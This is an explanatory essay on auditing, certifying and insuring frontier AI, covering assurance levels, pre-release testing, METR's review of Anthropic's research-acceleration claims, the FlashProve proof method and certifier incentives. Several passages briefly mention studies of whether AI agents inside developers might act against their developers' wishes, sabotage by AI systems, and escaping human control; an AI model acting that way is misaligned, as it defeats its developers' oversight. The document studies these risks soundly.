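### Four levels of assurance

Trust in an opinion like this one should depend on what the auditor saw, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the reader must still take on trust |
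|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, past incidents, staff from several departments | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
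| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites, with unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-tested cryptography |

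At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Audits at either level can catch carelessness, but a company determined to deceive the auditor would probably succeed.

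Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to catch deliberate deception, which is much harder. To rule out that a company is secretly training a dangerous model, an auditor needs a complete account of how the company uses its computing power, and nobody yet has a reliable way to produce one. AAL-4 also requires checks that nobody has tampered with the chips themselves. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer, and a body that inspects their work, but these organisations do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027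 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

### Who tests models before release

Most outside checks are narrower than an audit. A developer lets specialists test a new model for a few weeks before launch, usually to see whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or whether it deceives its users. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared these arrangements, relying heavily on the companies' own accounts.

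| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including US and UK government bodies | 2 to 3 weeks | A version without safety training or filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks | The model with its filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks | A version without safety training or filters |
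| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | An early version of the model |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not stated | A version without safety training or filters |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – |

Giving testers long access doesn't prove much by itself. xAI reported the longest access, but customers cannot judge testers whose names they don't know, and xAI received an F in the institute's next index.

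Testers also had limited control over what the public learned. OpenAI's outside testers needed the company's approval to publish findings from before the launch, and OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts appeared in its own safety document. The outside tests finished only after the model was in wide use inside the company, too late to prevent any harm from that use.

Outsiders began to directly examine AI developers' internal use of AI in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes.

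In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to those removals.

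Other evaluators face tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets.

The terms of an engagement matter as much as the name of the evaluator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days after Anthropic's announcement, but this METR review was done under older terms. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a customer who saw only METR's name on both pieces of work might assume that they were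 equally thorough.

### How METR corrected Anthropic's account

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). A company whose models improve faster has less time to notice and fix dangers.

METR could read a private version of the same report, which was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was an acceleration of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would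 have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

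A court would have struggled to call Anthropic's statement false, since 1.97 is less than two. An auditor can point out that a literally true statement is misleading, while the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a company from making one.

METR published a broader assessment on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks studying internal records and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

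The public evidence is therefore consistent with either a large or a small acceleration. METR had better evidence for its conclusion that the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but Anthropic redacted most of it. Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it removed. Brinsa reports that METR conceded readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

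Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is reasonable, but it would also suit a company with something to hide, and readers have to trust METR to have noticed if that were so.

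Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The review resembles AAL-2 in its length and in the range of internal records METR saw, but it covered only one question about the company.

The finding gave customers little they could use, since a hospital cannot tell from the pace of Anthropic's research whether Claude will miss a diagnosis. Some investors may even have welcomed it, because it suggested that Anthropic's products were improving faster than the company had admitted.

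### Trade secrets

Auditors often need the information that a developer most wants to protect. A list of what a model trained on, for instance, may reveal both where its dangerous knowledge came from and how to build a competitor. The risk of a leak grows when rivals share an auditor. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website.

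Other industries have found ways to protect confidential information during audits, and Brundage and colleagues recommend adopting them. Auditors can work on the company's premises and on its computers. Different auditors can examine different parts of the business, so that none of them sees everything. Researchers have also tested secure computing environments in which the auditor cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the auditor's questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in one such trial, but so far the technique has worked only on small systems that no customer uses.

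These measures let auditors, but not the public, see more. One option is to give the full report to someone who can check the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should want to see METR's complete report, which ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted it.

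### Too few auditors and too few standards

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with new documents and to miss whatever they don't reach.

The METR assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, repeating it every quarter at the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would take 990 person-weeks a year, or roughly 22 full-time experts. That many could surely be found, but they would answer only one question about each company. A full audit would need more people because it would also cover misuse, security and harm to users.

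Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them also own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar these people from leading audits of companies they hold shares in, but would let them help with specific technical questions if they disclosed the holding. Audits also take up the time of a developer's own experts. For example, two of Anthropic's leading specialists on the subject under review met frequently with METR's staff and spent substantial time collecting data for them.

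Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about auditing before there is enough to audit against (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules. AI developers do not yet make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. More auditors would not solve this problem. An auditor can still check whether a company kept a simple promise, such as to run a test before release, but on the largest risks, a published opinion may be little more than the judgement of a few well-informed people.

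### Findings that go out of date

METR's review of the August risk report covered models from mid-July and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Anthropic's customers switch to new models quickly, so many will have stopped using the reviewed models by the time such a review appears, or will stop soon after.

A finding can also become outdated without any change to the model's name. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance each week of making a change that matters to safety, such as relaxing a filter. The chance that an initial finding still holds after 11 weeks, the length of METR's assessment, is 0.9^11, or about 31%.

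Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the product constantly for changes. Each finding would state the model version and safety settings it depends on, and would lapse automatically if these changed.

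The industry has not agreed on which changes to an AI system should invalidate an audit finding. If every small update did, customers would rarely have a valid finding, but if only the release of a new model did, a developer could remove important safeguards and keep its audit. Meanwhile, a hospital could set a threshold in its own contract, for example by requiring notice whenever the developer changes the safety settings named in the audit.

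### Proving which model gave an answer

Even a recent audit is useless to a customer whose provider secretly runs a cheaper model than the one the auditor examined. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to look for statistical patterns that identify a model. Anthropic and several partners released a stricter method, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It uses cryptography and works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which does not reveal the weights themselves.
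2. The provider answers a question and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint generated the answer.
3. The customer or auditor checks the proof using the fingerprint, the question and the answer. If the answer came from another model, the check fails.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the results of a trial with Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in roughly 20 seconds. Producing the proof took about 72 times as much computing as normal use of the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

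Proving every answer would be too expensive, but a customer might need proof for only a few. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers. A customer who demands proof for 29 answers, chosen at random after they arrive, has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.9^29). If those 29 came from 29,000 requests, the proofs would add about 7% to the provider's computing.

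FlashProve can't yet do this for a commercial chatbot. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles only short texts and one type of model. It also requires a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same question. Commercial services usually work differently. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with what the special version would have written, and none matched completely. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the special version to everyone. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

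The proof also covers only the model. It would not reveal that a provider had switched off a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, so an auditor would still have to monitor the rest of the system.

### Audits as a selling point

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers that pass rigorous audits gain a competitive advantage, especially with governments and regulated industries. An audit saves a hospital the work of investigating each supplier. If a patient later sued, the hospital could also cite the audit as evidence that it had chosen the model with reasonable care. That protection is valuable to the hospital even if it cares little about the risks the auditor examined.

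The audit fee should not deter a large developer. A $1 million audit would cost about $84 for each of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 largest customers. A small developer with 20 customers would have to recover $50,000 from each, so audits could give large developers another advantage. The earlier example, in which a six-week wait costs $300 million, suggests that delay costs a large developer far more than the fee. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep outside testing short or to let auditors finish after the launch, when many customers have already bought.

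The argument is plausible, but there is no good public evidence yet that a customer has chosen a model because of an audit like METR's. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that stand to gain from demand for audits, such as Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

An audit is most likely to win contracts if it covers risks to the buyer, but auditors of frontier AI have so far concentrated on risks to the wider public. METR's reviews, for example, mostly concern large-scale dangers such as sabotage by AI systems and runaway progress in AI research. Data security is the exception, since business customers can already ask OpenAI for an independent auditor's report on it.

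### If every developer had an audit

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to become nearly universal. Auditors who see several companies can spread good practice, and an accident at one careless developer could damage trust in all the others. They warn that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage because they alone bear the cost. This is in tension with the claim that an audit is an advantage. Both can be true only if some buyers reward audits and others ignore them.

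The earlier example assumes that all buyers understand audits and care about the results. A safe product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 85 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 60 and costs 50. If only one firm can prove its product is safe, it can charge 90. With an audit that is always accurate and costs 2 per sale, it makes a profit of 3 per sale.

Then every rival becomes safe and passes the same audit. Competition pushes the price down to 87, which just covers the cost of the product and the audit. The profit of 3 disappears, and buyers now gain 13 from each purchase. A firm that went back to selling an unsafe product would lose money, because it would have to charge 47 or less to give buyers the same gain, and the product costs 50 to make.

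Wide adoption would therefore remove the individual advantage, at least for an audit that companies simply pass or fail. Firms would stay safe to keep their customers but would earn nothing extra for it. Brundage and colleagues seem to accept this when they describe audits becoming a normal part of entering the market. But losing the advantage weakens the reason to go first, because a developer that spends heavily on preparing for an audit can earn the money back only until its rivals catch up. And for dangers that buyers don't pay to avoid, a developer that skipped the audit would not lose business to competitors, so something else, such as a law, would have to make it take part.

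A careful developer could keep an advantage if audits also showed how safe each company was, or how closely the auditor had looked. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have all signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News. If all six keep their word, none will stand out from the others by saying that outsiders evaluate its models. A developer with an AAL-2 audit could still distinguish itself from one with an AAL-1 audit if customers knew what the levels meant.

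## Certificates, insurance and who pays the certifier

A hospital that wants an AI system to answer its phones is unlikely to read a 100-page audit report. A certificate is easier to use, because it reduces an examiner's work to a statement that a product met a published standard on a given date. Insurance could make the choice easier still, because if insurers charge less to cover a safer product, a buyer can compare premiums without knowing anything about AI. Certificates and insurance both depend on an honest examiner, but the company being examined usually chooses and pays that examiner.

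### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is the leading certificate for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). One of AIUC's founders was an early Anthropic employee, and another had been chief operating officer of METR.

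The July 2026 version has 51 requirements, some of them optional. AIUC listed them in its *Response to Consultation*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each customer's data away from other customers |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from exceeding its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful answers every three months |
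| Reliability | 4 | Have outside experts test for invented answers every three months |
| Accountability | 15 | Name someone who must approve each important change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Most of these requirements protect the business that uses the agent, or that business's customers. Only the last two mainly address misuse that harms the wider public, and a company can meet them by implementing *or documenting* safeguards. AIUC-1 therefore concentrates on the harms that buyers have most reason to pay to avoid.

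Certification works roughly as follows, according to Schellman (2026) and Sensiba (2026), two of the auditing firms involved:

1. The company decides which agent to certify and hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor examines the company's policies, code, settings and logs, and sends AIUC a report.
3. AIUC tests the agent itself, with thousands of simulated attacks and awkward requests.
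4. AIUC reviews all the evidence and issues the certificate.
5. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. Mindgard adds that AIUC has not published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test.

Quarterly testing is an advantage over the one-off reviews in the previous section, since agents change often. But the cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the company can choose what the auditor examines. A hospital that buys a phone agent from a certified company could find that the certificate covers a different agent, or the same one without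 access to patient records.

The number of tests also varies. AIUC ran more than 5,000 simulations on the voice agents of ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, while KPMG (2026) reports just over 900 tests of its own agent. By the earlier rule of thumb (3/*n*), an agent that passed 5,000 tests without a failure would probably have a failure rate below 0.06% on such tests, compared with about 0.33% for one that passed 900. Before AIUC issues the certificate, companies can also fix weaknesses that the tests expose. This makes the agent safer, but buyers can then infer less from a clean final result about attacks that nobody tried.

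### The companies that hold it

ElevenLabs announced its AIUC-1 certificate in February 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, followed in May, and KPMG in August. CPA Practice Advisor reports that BlackLine, whose software automates corporate accounting, announced its certificate on 18 November. LRQA, which offers AIUC-1 services, also names UiPath and Intercom as early adopters. None of these companies is a frontier developer.

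Fieldguide calls itself the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work. KPMG says it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn the certificate, and BlackLine says it was the first platform of its kind for financial operations to do so. As with audits, being first helps a company only until its competitors are certified too.

KPMG's agent interviews the firm's own staff to collect their expertise, so the certificate can't help sell the agent. It may still help KPMG persuade clients that the firm handles AI carefully. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risks.

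In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the more established American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used report in which an accountant examines how a company protects customers' data. The new service combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

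This partly answers one of Zeltser's doubts. AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. So until October, AIUC-1's authority came almost entirely from AIUC. A company that already buys SOC 2 reports may also find it easy to add an AI certificate, and its customers already know how to ask for one.

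### Evidence of faster sales

AIUC argues that the certificate removes an obstacle to buying. Its press release *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) claims that over 95% of companies' AI pilots never reach full use, mainly because of legal and security concerns. Schellman similarly says that purchases slow down while each customer does its own risk assessment. If one certificate replaced even half of those assessments, sellers would save a great deal of time.

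But neither company gives figures for how much faster a certified agent sells. ElevenLabs says big companies are adopting its agents increasingly fast, but that was already happening before the certificate could have had much effect. By the time of the announcement, employees at more than 75% of the 500 largest US companies were using its technology. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) found that startup founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get the certificate is that customers ask for it, but there is no good public evidence on how many do.

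### How an insurer turns safety into a price

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size, and adds its costs. A simple formula for the yearly premium is

$$P = \frac{pL + m}{1 - e}$$

Here *p* is the chance of a claim in a year, *L* is the average claim, *m* is a margin for the risk that these estimates are wrong, and *e* is the share of the premium that covers expenses and profit.

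Suppose a certified customer-service agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 million claim, while an uncertified one has a 4% chance. The expected losses are $20,000 and $80,000. If *e* is 20% and the insurer adds no margin, the premiums are $25,000 and $100,000. A customer would save $75,000 a year by choosing the certified agent, so its maker could charge up to that much more and still win the sale.

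A customer can compare two quotes from an insurer without understanding the safety tests. The insurer will lose money if it misjudges the risk, so a low premium is more credible than a slogan.

If the insurer can't tell the two kinds of agent apart and insures equal numbers of each, it has to charge $62,500 for both. Users of safe agents then pay two and a half times what their risk justifies, and some will drop out, like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's market.

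In July 2025, Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Goldman that agents which pass the audit "could get better terms", much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. No public figures yet show that a certified agent costs less to insure than a similar uncertified one. AIUC does say that test results persuaded "leading insurers" to insure ElevenLabs, the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers losses such as those from an agent that gives a customer wrong information. AIUC's announcement does not name the insurers or give the price.

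### Too few claims to learn from

Insurers covering AI have very few past accidents to learn from, while car insurers have millions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applies nine tests of insurability and finds that generative AI clearly fails three. Insurers can't estimate how often losses will occur or how large they might be, and they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

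In the example, an insurer would need to cover about 420 certified and 420 uncertified agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between claim rates of 1% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. By then, many of the agents would run on newer models. Until it has this data, the insurer must guess how much the certificate is worth. If it added a margin of $20,000 to the certified agent's expected loss, that agent's premium would rise to $50,000 and the discount would shrink from $75,000 to $50,000.

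Before claims data exist, an insurer can use the test results behind a certificate to help assess risk. But nobody has shown how well success in AIUC's tests predicts claims.

CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which American pilots report near misses. The database would help insurers estimate how often AI fails, but they would also need to know how many agents were in use without incident.

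### Failures that happen all at once

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 of the certified agents above. Each year it collects $25 million in premiums and expects ten claims totaling $20 million. If failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is below 1%, so moderate reserves are enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it makes every agent fail. The average yearly loss is still $20 million, but the insurer loses nothing in most years and $2 billion in a year when the fault occurs. To be sure of paying every claim, it would need about $2 billion in reserve. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for tying up that money, the cost would be $100 million a year, or $100,000 per policy, four times the original premium.

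Real portfolios lie between these extremes, but many agents depend on the same few models. CSIS thinks no insurer has credibly priced this risk yet. Specialised AI policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer, while some legal claims already run into the billions. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Premiums may therefore reward a developer for preventing routine errors, but they can't yet reward it much for preventing a catastrophe.

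Insurance can also make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay part of each claim. Since a policy covers only what the customer would otherwise have to pay, insurers have no reason to give discounts for preventing harm that nobody can sue over.

### Policies that leave AI out

Many businesses already have some insurance cover for AI that they haven't paid for, because their ordinary policies predate generative AI and neither include nor exclude it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites an AIUC report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent" in this way. Insurers that charge nothing for AI risk can't offer a discount for reducing it.

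Insurers have begun to close this gap. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators by late 2025 for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. In 2026 more than 60 insurers applied to exclude AI from future policies. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not mean it has done so.

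These exclusions could help companies that sell proven safety. A business that loses its silent cover might buy a separate AI policy, and the insurer could then demand a certificate. Riedenstein points to cyber insurance, where insurers' worries helped make safeguards such as a second login step standard. CSIS agrees that insurers shaped companies' computer security, but adds that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' claims about their defences.

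Exclusions could also leave businesses without insurance. A large bank might then test its AI more carefully because it would bear the losses itself, but a small firm might decide not to use AI at all. Neither response would necessarily create demand for certificates.

Some insurers have started to offer cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating it directly, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before insuring them. An insurer that does its own checks doesn't need AIUC-1, though it may still save money by using someone else's tests.

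AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in making uninsured AI look dangerous. PYMNTS reports that some in the insurance industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. But the regulatory filings show that many insurers share at least some of the concern.

### Why even an honest certifier may reveal little

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri asked how much a certifier with no competitors would tell buyers. In his model, the certifier measures quality perfectly and never lies. It announces a fee and decides in advance how much of its findings to publish. Each seller then chooses whether to buy a certificate.

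The five developers from the earlier example have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers pay 1 for each point, but now developers can't prove their own scores.

If the certifier publishes exact scores, it can earn at most about 90, by charging just under 30 to each of the developers scoring 90, 70 and 50. Buyers value the two uncertified developers at 20, their average score. A higher fee would drive away the developer scoring 50, and a fee low enough to attract the one scoring 30 would bring in less in total.

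Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays and publishes no scores. If all five developers buy it, buyers learn nothing about which products are safer, so they value each one at the average, 50. They assume a developer without a certificate is the worst one, with a score of 10. Each developer will therefore pay almost 40 for the certificate, and the certifier earns nearly 200, more than twice as much as before.

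The developer with 10 pays to look average, and the one with 90 pays to avoid looking terrible. After the fee, both are left with about 10. The certifier takes nearly all the gain from certification by withholding what it knows, without ever lying.

This result depends on buyers assuming the worst about any developer without a certificate. Lizzeri also considered markets where some products are so bad that nobody should buy them. The certifier then has a reason to reject those products, but it still doesn't rank the rest. His model therefore predicts something like a pass mark, which is what most certificates offer.

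Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn, but his model assumes that they can't cheat. In practice, certifiers can make their checks easier to pass, and competition may encourage them to do so. Zeltser describes how auditors that promise "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports have threatened the credibility of those reports.

AIUC-1 fits Lizzeri's prediction in some ways. AIUC has little direct competition, and its certificate has no grades, so an agent that barely passed gets the same badge as one that did extremely well. But AIUC publishes its requirements, so buyers can see what a pass means, and certified companies can show customers the detailed report. Insurers also want more than a badge, because they lose money if they charge the same premium for a barely adequate agent as for an excellent one. If they insist on full test results, AIUC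 has a commercial reason to reveal more, at least to them.

### A privacy seal on less trustworthy sites

In the early 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), checked sites with the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

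Untrustworthy sites were probably more likely to seek the seal because they had more to gain from it and could get it easily. The seal did not make sites worse. A site that planned to send spam had more need to reassure visitors than a well-known shop did. A similar seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, did not attract an unusual share of bad sites.

SiteAdvisor's ratings are an imperfect test of the seal. TRUSTe mainly certified sites' privacy policies, and a site could follow its policy and still send spam, though visitors were unlikely to know that.

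In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The case is a warning about any certificate whose value depends on repeated tests that customers can't see.

AIUC-1 should be harder for a bad company to get than TRUSTe's seal, because AIUC tests the agent by attacking it and an outside auditor examines its code. But the certificate is voluntary, and a startup with no reputation has more reason to buy it than a company that people already trust. Researchers could use Edelman's method to check whether this is a problem, by comparing insurance claims or incidents involving certified agents with those involving uncertified agents that do similar jobs. As policies accumulate, AIUC's insurance partners will have some of the best data for this comparison.

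### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement. About half of the 473 factories in the experiment kept the old system.

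For the other half, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, mainly those that had polluted the most.

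The experiment is strong evidence that a dishonest audit system can improve quickly if auditors no longer depend on the companies they examine. Because most of the changes were introduced at the same time, it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, since the regulator could punish them. An AI company that gets a bad report when seeking a voluntary certificate can usually keep the report private.

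Measuring smoke is also much simpler than testing an AI agent. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two honest teams attacking the same agent may find different weaknesses. A second check would therefore be better at catching an AI auditor who invented results than one who didn't look very hard.

### The critics' charge and the founders' reply

Zeltser's main concern about AIUC is how many jobs it does. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. He compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

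AIUC can earn more if more companies pass, because it can sell them insurance, and it can make passing easier by writing an easier standard or choosing easier tests. Customers also choose their own auditors, which was a weakness in Gujarat too. AIUC limits this weakness by doing the technical tests itself, so a company can't shop around for a lenient tester, and by watching new auditors at work. Sensiba, for example, had to audit the customer-service company Cresta under AIUC's observation before receiving full accreditation.

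The founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because if AIUC certifies a dangerous agent, the resulting claims will hurt AIUC itself. This would be an important difference from credit rating agencies, which did not have to cover investors' losses.

The strength of the reply depends on how much of each claim AIUC bears. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner such as Beazley issues the policy and pays the claims, while AIUC designs the insurance and earns a commission, which may be larger when claims are low. If so, AIUC loses some income when a certified agent fails, but the partner pays the claim.

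Suppose AIUC makes a profit of $15,000 a year from each certificate. In the insurance example, an unsafe agent causes $60,000 a year more in expected claims than a safe one. If AIUC had to pay all of that, it would lose $45,000 a year by certifying an unsafe agent, so it would refuse. If its commission fell by only 10% of the extra claims, or $6,000, it would still make $9,000 by certifying the agent. Refusing would be more profitable only if AIUC bore more than 25% of the extra claims. If only half of certified companies bought the insurance, that threshold would rise to 50%.

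These numbers are invented, and they leave out AIUC's reputation. A young certifier has a lot to lose if the first agents it certifies fail badly, and insurers could stop working with it. But reputation didn't protect the rating agencies' customers or visitors to TRUSTe-certified sites very well, and the insurance gives AIUC no reason to prevent harms that the policies don't cover.

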